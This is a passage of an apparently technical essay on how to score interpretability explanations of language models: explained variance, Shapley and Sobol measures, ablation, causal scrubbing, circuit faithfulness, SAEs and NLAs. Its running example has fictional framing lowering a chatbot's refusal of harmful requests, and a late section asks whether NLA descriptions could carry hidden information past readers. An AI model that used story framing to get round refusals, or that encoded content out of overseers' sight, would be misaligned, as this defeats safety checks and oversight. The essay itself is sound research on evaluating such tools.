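| Fiction, then harm | 100 + 1,325 | 121 + 848 |
| Explained by both | 1,425 | 969 |

A story lowers this chatbot's refusal score for harmful requests and leaves it unchanged for harmless ones. But with the correlated prompts, stories have a mean score of 45 and plain requests a mean of 23, so a researcher who started with fiction would wrongly conclude that the chatbot is stricter with stories. The 121 that fiction adds as the first level comes from the harm that usually accompanies it. The 128 that fiction adds after harm does reflect what fiction changes, because it comes from comparing stories with plain requests that are equally harmful.

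Two factors can be correlated even when the amounts they explain separately add up to nearly what they explain together. In the correlated figures, harm and fiction have a correlation of 0.6, but separately they explain 841 + 121 = 962, almost exactly the 969 they explain together. Because of the correlation, the sum counts 57 twice, but it also omits the 64 that only their interaction explains, and the two nearly cancel.

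Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram*, describe the same problem in neuroscience. Researchers who predict brain responses often draw the variance explained by two predictors as overlapping circles, and calculate the overlap as:

overlap = R² of the first + R² of the second − R² of both

The "overlap" between two predictors can be negative, unlike an area. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, one predictor explains half of the variance, the other explains none, and together they explain all of it, so the overlap is minus one half. The same could happen with refusal. Suppose a number inside the network is the sum of two unrelated quantities with equal variance, the danger of a request and the length of the prompt. If refusal depends only on danger, the number explains 50% of the variance in refusal and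 length explains 0%. Subtracting the length from the number gives the danger exactly, so together they explain 100%.

This is called suppression, and Xiang and colleagues report that it occurs for half of the possible combinations of correlations between two predictors and an outcome. Because of suppression, it is unsafe to test distinctions one at a time and discard any that explain nothing. In the example, doing so would discard prompt length and with it the chance to explain the other half of the variance.

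Xiang and colleagues also show that the shares of variance two correlated predictors explain separately can add up to the share they explain together. For instance, predictors that correlate at 0.6 and 0.2 with the outcome, and at 0.6 with each other, explain 36% and 4% separately and exactly 40% together. They also point out that a new predictor can overfit and lower the explained variance on held-out data, as the 80 small kinds of prompt did. A Venn diagram cannot show this negative contribution.

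They conclude that variance is not a fixed quantity to be divided among predictors. This is consistent with the law of total variance, which divides the variance among nested levels in a given order, but the share assigned to each distinction can change with the order.

### Measures that don't depend on an order

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) gives each factor, and each combination of factors, its own term:

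mean score = overall mean + effects of single factors + effects of pairs + effects of larger groups

The effect of a group of factors is the average score when those factors are held fixed, minus the overall mean and the effects of all smaller groups within it. For the even mix of prompts, this gives the formula from the previous section, 40 + 35h − 10s − 10hs, with h for harm and s for stories. The variances of its terms are 1,225, 100 and 100, which add up to 1,425. The order of the factors doesn't matter, and the interaction has its own term instead of being credited to whichever factor comes second.

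This stops working when the factors are correlated, because the terms are then correlated too and their variances no longer sum to the total variance. Statisticians have extended functional ANOVA to dependent factors, but Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, object that the extension can give a factor that has an effect negative importance, ranking it below a factor with no effect. They also object that the extension fails if some combinations of factors never occur. In their example, the variables for a sea turtle's weight include whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs, which can't both be true. Many combinations are also impossible in prompts. For example, a request can't ask how to make a nerve agent without involving chemistry.

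Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, summarize each factor with two numbers. If m is the mean score for a prompt's kind, Y the behavior score, Xᵢ the factor in question and X₋ᵢ all the other factors, then:

first-order index = Var(E[m | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(m | X₋ᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

A factor's first-order index is the share of variance it explains when it is added first, and its total index is the share it adds when it is added last. If the factors are independent, the difference between the two is the factor's part in interactions. If they are dependent, the difference also reflects correlation, and the Sobol' indices discussed in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) no longer divide the variance into proportions that sum to one.

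Shapley effects do divide all the explained variance among the factors. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. If v(u) is the variance explained by a set of factors u, and d is the number of factors:

Shapley effect of factor i = sum over sets u without i of [|u|! × (d − |u| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(u and i) − v(u)]

|u| is the number of factors in u, and the weight is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in u come before i. The Shapley effect is therefore the factor's average increment over all orders. Dividing it by Var(Y) gives the factor's share of the total variance. With independent factors, the Shapley effect equals the factor's own variance plus an equal part of the variance from each interaction it is part of, so it is 1,225 + 50 for harm and 100 + 50 for fiction.

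| Share of total variance | Harm, independent | Fiction, independent | Harm, correlated | Fiction, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 81.7% | 6.7% | 80.6% | 11.6% |
| Total Sobol index | 88.3% | 13.3% | 81.2% | 12.3% |
| Shapley effect | 85.0% | 10.0% | 80.9% | 11.9% |

Shapley effects are never negative, and Owen and Prieur explain that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole, interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor that never adds anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. But a factor can add to the explained variance without having any effect on the behavior. If refusal depended only on harm, and typing in capital letters had a correlation of 0.6 with harm, capitals would get 18% of the explained variance and harm 82%.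 Capitals would explain 36% when counted before harm and nothing when counted after it, and the Shapley effect is the average of the two. Shapley effects therefore divide predictive credit fairly, but they can't show which factors the AI model responds to.

The amount of computation also rises steeply. Sobol indices for d factors require 2d + 1 explained variances: one for each factor alone, one for each set that leaves out a single factor, and one for the full set. Shapley effects and a complete functional ANOVA require one for every non-empty set of factors. For 10 factors, that means 1,023 instead of 21, and for 20 factors, more than a million instead of 41.

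Iooss and Prieur describe reducing computation by averaging over a random sample of orders instead of all of them, or by replacing a slow simulation with a fast statistical approximation. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) shows how to compute intervals that cover the errors from both the sampling and the approximation. With language models, researchers can reuse the same recorded runs for every set of factors, so getting enough prompts is the harder problem. Twenty yes-or-no distinctions make more than a million kinds of prompt, and any realistic study would have no examples of most of them.

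The full calculation often isn't worth doing. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) points out that, for independent factors, the Shapley effect always lies between the two Sobol indices, so it needs to be calculated only if the indices are far apart. Researchers who choose their own prompts can make the factors independent by running every combination of factor values equally often.

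### When to fix the order

A fixed order is justified when the finer level determines the coarser one. For example, if the coarse level is "harmful or not" and the finer one names the type of harm, or "none", then the type determines whether the request is harmful. Putting the type first would leave nothing for the coarse level to add, even if the coarse level is important.

Shapley effects are misleading when levels are nested. Suppose one variable is "harmful or not" and another is the full sorting into four kinds. The coarse variable explains 81.7% of the variance if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 40.8%. The four-kind variable gets 54.2%. The coarse variable loses half its credit only because someone has added a finer one. The increments from coarse to fine are the right figures here, since they measure how much more someone learns by accepting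 a more detailed explanation.

Starting with a coarse level can also settle disagreements about the finer factors. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) traces conflicts between explanation methods to interactions and dependence between features. In one of its examples, the effect of X₁ on the output is 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A method that averages over X₂ finds that X₁ has no effect, while a method that counts interactions in full finds a large one. When the data are split by the value of X₂, both methods report an effect of 3X₁ where X₂ is +1 and −3X₁ where it is −1. Splitting prompts by harm has the same benefit. Every method then finds that a story lowers the refusal score by 40 points among harmful requests and has no effect among harmless ones, however often harm and fiction occur together.

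Sorting by harm first was still a choice, since a series that starts with fiction is just as properly nested. The research question can determine the order. A company that already filters harmful requests and wants to know whether it should also look for stories needs to know how much more variance fiction explains once harm is accounted for. If the question doesn't favor one order, the researcher should report each distinction's share both when it comes first and when it comes last. A large gap between the two shares would mean that the headline figure depends on the order.

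*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* reports that, in a study of artificial agents, a measure of integration added only 2% to the explained variance. That figure could depend on the order in which the measures were entered, because integration came second of three and none of the three is a refinement of another. Integration may hardly matter, or the measure of broadcasting, entered first, may have already accounted for variance that the two share. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need to know how much integration adds when it is entered first and when it is entered last.

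## Testing whether the stated mechanism produces the behavior

Changing the order of the levels can't separate two variables that always move together. Suppose two numbers inside the chatbot are both high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Later layers use one, the danger number, to decide whether to refuse. They use the other, the tone number, only to make the reply more formal. Either number sorts the prompts into harmful and harmless, so each explains 81.7% of the variance in refusal. But if a researcher sets the danger number to its harmless value while the chatbot reads harmful requests, the mean refusal score falls from 75 to 5. Doing the same to the tone number leaves the score at 75.

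Real networks also carry information they don't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require, and that researchers' accuracy in reading a property from the activations doesn't necessarily reflect how much the property matters for behavior.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of the point. Let F(x) be the model's output as a function of its activation x, and compare it with:

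G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

Here x₁ is an activation that some prompt produces, and ζ is a direction perpendicular to every difference between activations that prompts produce. The added term is zero on all of those prompts, so F and G give identical outputs, correlations and explained variance. But if an intervention shifts the activation by u on average, its average effects under F and G differ by u · ζ. If u has any component outside the span of the observed differences, this gap can be any number, depending on the choice of ζ. So no statistic computed only from activations and outputs on prompts can determine the intervention's effect.

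Anyone with access to the network can get the missing information from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Guo and colleagues removed single SAE entries in four combinations of model and SAE. When the removal had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit between activations and outputs. The linear fit may have done worse than chance partly because it used only the last position in the text and predicted no change for entries active only earlier.

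### Changing one thing at a time

In ablation, the simplest intervention, a researcher removes a component's contribution and records how much the behavior score changes. The researcher can replace the component's activation with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a randomly chosen prompt (resampling). Averaging and resampling remove only what differs between prompts, while zeroing also removes what is constant, so the first two fit better with explained variance, which also concerns differences between prompts.

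Activation patching copies an activation from a source prompt into a run on another prompt. A natural score is the share of the difference that the copy transfers:

share transferred = (patched score − original score) ÷ (source score − original score)

Copying the danger number from a typical harmful request into a run on a harmless one raises refusal from 5 to 75, which is 100% of the difference in refusal between the two requests. Copying the tone number transfers 0% of it. Like explained variance, this score is 0 for a variable that accounts for none of the difference and 1 for one that accounts for all of it, but it describes a pair of prompts instead of a distribution.

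The direction of the copy can change the result. Suppose the chatbot had two danger detectors and refused whenever either was active. Copying one active detector into a harmless run would cause a refusal, but switching one off in a harmful run would do nothing, because the other would still be active. A researcher who only switched detectors off would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Interchange interventions test the more specific claim that part of the network plays the role of a variable in a stated algorithm. They are a standard tool of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for this kind of research. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives an example from addition. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying the one, some part of its activation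 should represent the carry. The researcher copies that part from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, into the run on 17 + 25. With its carry set to zero, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42, so if that part does represent the carry, the model should also answer 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the algorithm and the model give the same answer. For the carry in Llama 3.1, the method that used the algorithm to learn where to look scored 54% on average over layers and 65% at the best layer. For the position of the correct answer in easy multiple-choice science questions, it scored 74% on average and 84% at the best layer. So either the carry explanation is at best incomplete, or the method failed to find where the model stores the carry. SAE entries did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation.

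Unlike explained variance, this accuracy counts a near miss as fully wrong and doesn't subtract what a trivial guess would score. On one task, Mueller and colleagues instead report the mean squared error between the algorithm's predicted output and the model's output after the intervention. Dividing that error by the variance of the model's outputs after the interventions and subtracting the result from one would give an explained variance for interventions.

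### Causal scrubbing

The tests above change one component or variable at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once by changing everything that the explanation allows. The researcher states which parts of the network matter, what each represents, and how they connect. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a prompt at random as the reference.
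2. For each part that matters, pick another prompt on which that part should represent the same thing, and use the activation from there.
3. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, use activations from a random prompt.
4. Repeat for the inputs to each part that matters, down to the text itself, and compare the result with the model's normal performance.

When an explanation consists only of a claim about which prompts are equivalent, a simple form of this test gives the same figure as explained variance. Suppose the claim is that refusal depends only on whether a request is harmful. Scrubbing swaps each prompt for a random one of the same kind and compares the two refusal scores. The mean squared difference between two independent scores from the same distribution is twice the variance of that distribution. The variance within each kind averages 275, so the mean squared difference after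 scrubbing is 550. The variance across all prompts is 1,500, so the difference for two prompts drawn from the whole distribution is 3,000. The share recovered is 1 − 550 ÷ 3,000, or 81.7%.

The two measures give different results once the explanation names components. If someone claims that the tone number carries the information about harm and that nothing else matters, scrubbing replaces the danger number with one from a random prompt. Refusal then no longer depends on the reference prompt, and the explanation recovers 0% instead of 81.7%.

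Redwood Research measured loss instead of squared differences:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when measured against randomly reassigned correct answers. One experiment used a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood Research had identified three attention heads that determine the model's answer. Two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks the nesting. Adding a claim about how the first two heads work gave 88%, adding one about the third gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The separate drops of 12 and 16 points add up exactly to the combined drop of 28, which suggests that the two claims have separate faults.

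Adding detail to the mechanism lowered the score here because a more detailed mechanism specifies more of what each part ignores, so scrubbing can replace more. A refinement instead adds distinctions between prompts, so fewer prompts count as equivalent, and it can never lower the true explained variance.

The other experiment resembles adding levels. Redwood Research studied induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. The usual simple account recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance. This rose to 86% when the researchers let the mechanism match three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one and let information through some additional paths. A report in the style of the standard would attribute 35% to the simple account and 51 points to the additions, and list the remaining 14% as unexplained.

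Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood Research authors, later wrote that few people had built on the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. He thinks they look bad because they are unimpressive. The team stopped working on interpretability a few months after the results, and he doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models that aren't toys. Another researcher replied that the method had been used on small models, and that an explanation of how one of them does modular arithmetic held up quite well. Shlegeris is pessimistic about explanations that capture nearly everything. Under the standard, a coarse level can explain less, but its score must still reflect what is missing.

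### Circuit scores and why they can exceed 100%

Most tests of circuits in language models are simpler than scrubbing. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how well the rest performs. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) ÷ (full model − empty)

Each term in the formula is the model's average preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The formula equals one minus the ratio of the circuit's shortfall to the empty model's, both measured against the full model. It closely resembles explained variance, but the shortfalls aren't squared, so exceeding the full model's preference raises the score. Suppose some components raise the preference by 6 and others lower it by 2, so the full model's preference is 4 and the empty model's is 0. A circuit with only the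 components that raise the preference scores 6 ÷ 4, or 150%. Explained variance would treat the extra 2 as an error.

Faithfulness can also differ from explained variance because it compares averages. Among harmful requests in the refusal example, plain ones have a mean score of 95 and stories 55. A circuit that gave 55 to plain requests and 95 to stories would have the right average, 75, so it would be 100% faithful. As a prediction of the individual scores, it would explain about minus 250% of the variance. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) substitute an SAE's reconstruction for the real activation, and they guard against this kind of cancellation by taking the absolute change in loss on each stretch of text before averaging. They also say that their test concerns predictions and doesn't show what individual SAE entries cause.

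In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the cancellation happens in practice. They re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study had reported an average score of 87%, but scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

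The 87% also depended on the method. Ablating connections between components gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole components, and resampling gave lower scores than averaging. The version closest to the original researchers' claim, which ablated connections at specific positions in the text, had a median well over 100%, while other versions gave results below 0%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a higher score than dividing one average by another. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

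They argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny network compiled from a known program, so how it works isn't in doubt. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input leaves this information intact, while replacing it with zeros destroys it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but all three found it perfectly once it was defined using the same ablation as the searches.

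Explained variance depends on the input distribution in a similar way. A researcher who wants to explain why GPT-2 produces a name at all should use zeros, and one who wants to explain which name it produces, given that it produces one, should use averages. As in that case, either score is meaningful if the paper states which question it answers.

### Faithfulness at every circuit size

A single circuit's score also depends on how large the researcher allowed it to be. Mueller and colleagues therefore test circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarize the resulting curve in two ways. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the connections:

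CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's in either direction, so zero is perfect. CMD is closer to the standard because it counts outperforming the model as an error.

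On the task of completing sentences with names, the best methods had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.03 in four models, while random circuits had about 0.7. On harder science questions, the best method for Llama 3.1 got no lower than 0.18. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later result on the same benchmark, a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma 2 on the name task, which means the circuits averaged 320% of the full model's preference for the right name. The same method had a CMD of 0.04, but circuits averaging 320% would have a CMD of at least 2.2. The method must therefore have chosen different circuits for the two measures, so no single explanation achieved both results.

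These curves are the closest existing practice to a level-by-level score, because they show how much each enlargement of the circuit adds. With the components from the earlier example, which raise the preference by 6 and lower it by 2, a curve might look like this:

| Share of connections | Preference for right answer | Faithfulness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 75% | +75 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 150% | +75 |
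| 20% | 4.4 | 110% | −40 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 100% | −10 |

The changes add up to 100%, but some are negative because no counterpart to the law of total variance applies. Enlarging the circuit to 20% makes it more like the model, yet this appears as a loss. It would appear as a gain if measured by squared errors on individual prompts.

The summary measures also hide most of the level-by-level detail a reader would want. Circuits with less than 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the area under the curve. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size and matched the model perfectly from then on would get a CMD of 0.1, which is better than the best result on the harder science questions. For this standard, it would be better to publish faithfulness at each size, especially the smallest. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*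 (2025) adds that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding components that work against the behavior, since including them early lowers faithfulness.

Researchers in the shared task could submit either one ranking of components or a separate circuit for each size. Only a ranking guarantees nested circuits, which the standard requires. Even nested circuits are levels only in a limited sense, because "the top 5% of connections" doesn't describe what the added connections do. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint that size can correspond to something meaningful. It estimates which part of the model, at a given size, best approximates the full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, is enough to reproduce the most likely next words.

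### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph gives the parts of a circuit readable labels. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's 2025 account of the method, replaces some of the model's components with a more interpretable network trained to imitate them. The graph shows how features (the entries in the replacement's dictionary) influence one another on a particular prompt. Error nodes represent the remainder, which is whatever the features fail to reproduce.

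Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids the error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's inputs that come from features or from the text itself, weighting nodes by their influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from the text to the output that pass only through features. It is stricter because a single error node disqualifies a path. If features supplied 90% of the input at each of three steps, completeness would be 90%, but replacement would be only 0.9³, or about 73%.

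*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building such graphs, reports a completeness of 0.95, a replacement score of about 0.8, and an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. This is the explained variance of activations, and a higher value doesn't guarantee better graphs. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the SAE with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error than one of the other SAEs (0.167 versus 0.162).

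Like explained variance, both scores divide a total into an explained part and a remainder. But the total is influence within a graph for one prompt, so graphs could score 0.95 on every prompt without explaining why the model refuses one request and answers another. The scores also count features in full even if nobody has interpreted them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a version that counts only features its method has sorted into groups, which is closer to measuring what a person could learn from the graph. Neither version tests whether the arrows are right, so researchers still have to change a feature and check whether the features downstream respond as the graph predicts.

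### An internal level for differences between prompts

The standard is more interesting if an internal level can explain variance that a behavioral level leaves unexplained. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a promising case. Language models can do much better or worse on the same task depending on how someone asks. When Llama 3.1 had to give the opposites of a fixed set of words, its accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. Saying that the model's task is to find opposites can't explain that difference, because the task was the same for every prompt.

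Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. On prompts about opposites, for example, some heads produce "opposite" or "reverse". For each of 17 simple tasks, they compared the heads they found using written instructions with those they found using worked examples. On average, 73% of the heads were the same.

They then copied the heads' average activations into prompts that contained only the question, such as "Japan:" with no mention of capitals. This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect. The heads were also weaker on prompts the model got wrong, and strengthening them corrected some of those answers.

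So there is good evidence that the heads affect accuracy, and some evidence that they help explain why it varies. But the main results don't show how much of the variance in accuracy between prompts the heads' activity explains. The 10–90% range refers to the performance that an intervention restores on prompts with no instructions. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy, but that comparison was between prompts with different numbers of worked examples. The number of examples is a behavioral property that anyone can count, and it might explain the same variance without reference to the heads.

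The missing figure would be easy to compute from data like these. The first level would be the task, the second would add the prompt's style and number of examples, and the third would add the strength of the heads. The increment at the third level, measured on new prompts, would show how much the heads explain beyond the visible text. Measuring the strength of the heads requires running the model at least partway. They still seem to be a legitimate level, because they represent the task rather than the answer itself, and changing them changes the answer.

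One of the failures suggests a further level. A prompt listing products and their makers included "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which could also be a product and its country. When asked about the Bluesmobile, a car made by Dodge, the model answered "America". On such prompts, the heads for naming the maker were weaker and the heads for naming the country were stronger. The strength of the competing task might therefore explain some of the variance that the strength of the intended task does not.

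### What interventions can't settle

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Yang and colleagues steered a model from JavaScript to Python by strengthening the relevant heads, but when they strengthened them too much, the model repeated "Python Python". Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the range of differences they had observed. That figure exaggerates the problem because each comparison used at most eleven prompts, and eleven activations can differ in at most ten independent directions out of thousands.

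Resampling avoids impossible values for any one component, but it can still produce impossible combinations of values. In the parenthesis experiment, a single scrubbed run could mix activations from 51 inputs. If performance then drops, the explanation may be wrong, or the later layers may be unable to handle the mixture. Smaller changes reduce this risk, but they show only how the model responds near its normal state.

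Networks can also compensate for damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites work in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs. When this happens, the effect of an ablation understates what the component normally does. An intervention can also overstate a component's role. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song because it also disrupts regions downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

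Different mechanisms can pass the same test. Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every harmful prompt in a dataset mentioned a chemical and no harmless prompt did, "this component detects harm" and "this component detects chemicals" would allow exactly the same replacements and get the same score. Adding harmful prompts without chemicals and harmless prompts with them would allow the test to distinguish the two explanations.

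An incomplete explanation can also score too high. A model might have one circuit that makes it refuse any request mentioning a poison and another that suppresses the refusal when the request is about pest control. On a dataset of dangerous requests, the second circuit only lowers performance, so an explanation that omits it could recover 100% of the performance. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever that would change the score most. Here the adversary would add the second circuit, which would move the score away from 100%.

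## Checking whether a false explanation could score as well

In the refusal example, someone could correctly separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones but label the two groups "rude" and "polite". The explained variance would still be 81.7%, because the calculation uses only the groups and their scores. Anyone who used the labels to sort new prompts would discover the mistake. Automatic methods often lack this safeguard, because the training that produces an explanation also produces the component that turns it into predictions. SAEs and NLAs have both reached high explained variance on activations with explanations that were mostly wrong.

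### A good score with most features missing

Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features to check an SAE's dictionary against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses artificial activations with known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at random strengths. They trained SAEs of four designs on these activations. Each SAE had 3,200 entries and could use about 20 at a time, so it had room for the correct dictionary.

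When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Common features dominate the score because a feature adds variance mainly in the activations that contain it. If features are independent and similar in strength, each one's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. In this experiment, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to about 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features then account for just over half of the variance, and the rarer half for about 0.7%. An SAE could miss the 1,600 rarest features, which in a chatbot might well include one for nerve agents, and lose less than one percentage point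 of explained variance.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, the same three designs still scored well but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, quite different dictionaries can approximate the same activations. The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of entries per activation, which leaves fewer of these alternatives. TopK also did better on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but it had no such advantage on real activations.

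### Baselines with random parts

For real activations, the same paper compares trained SAEs with versions that are partly random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which entries are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each entry adds to the reconstruction. One baseline keeps the decoder's directions random throughout training. Another keeps the encoder's weights random, so training has little say in what each entry responds to. A third starts with random directions and lets each one turn by at most 37 degrees. These are the results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

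| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best entry picks out texts of a given kind, where guessing scores 0.50. Editing measures whether swapping entries can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The paper also tests interpretability by having one language model describe an entry from the texts that activate it most, and another use the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the one whose directions were near a random start.

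These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they first appear. The baseline whose directions can turn is the closest match on most measures, and a turn of 37 degrees allows a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions. An entry that far from its random start can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) with almost any direction that training favors. By the paper's calculation, such an entry has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for labeling or editing.

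Scores on the editing test also vary little in some models, so matching a trained SAE on it means very little there. In a Llama model, one baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

Of the three measures, explained variance separated trained SAEs from the baselines most reliably. Across two designs and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so explained variance measures something that training achieves. But an SAE with random directions already explains 57% of the variance, and a reader who sees only the trained SAE's 85% will credit all of it to the learned dictionary.

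### How an NLA earns its score

The two language models in an NLA are copies of the model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues want to explain. The verbalizer, which writes the description, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, is cut off at the layer the activation came from. If h is the activation, V(h) the description and R the reconstructor, training minimizes:

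loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text behind each activation. This warm start typically gave an explained variance (FVE) of 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models, while a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. The summaries and the penalty keep the descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss itself has no term for readability or truth.

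### Starting from false descriptions

Another group of researchers tested how much it matters whether those first summaries are true, using NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA in the usual way. For the other, they asked Claude to identify each text's important features and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

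| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text Qwen was reading. By the end of training, 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible, yet its FVE was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary NLA's. Training for reconstruction also made the ordinary NLA's claims less likely to be true than they were after the warm start.

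In a milder test, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, and training removed it within 100 of about 780 rounds. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help tell activations apart, so it explains no variance and uses up limited space. Training on explained variance therefore removes irrelevant claims, but not false ones that vary with the activation.

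The researchers offer two hypotheses for the high score. The first is that a few true statements account for most of it. Even when Claude was making things up, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers that word, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA that started from final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 rounds, which supports this hypothesis.

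The second hypothesis is that the false claims also carry information. If Claude's false claims about cookery texts differ consistently from its false claims about sports texts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from them. The claims would then act as a code and mislead anyone who reads them as ordinary English.

Both hypotheses could be true, and a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.6 fits both. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. These trends were too noisy to use for judging single claims. The researchers also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the verbalizer doesn't seem to be encoding hidden information in its choice of words. This doesn't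 rule out the second hypothesis, because a faithful translation of a false claim keeps the same error.

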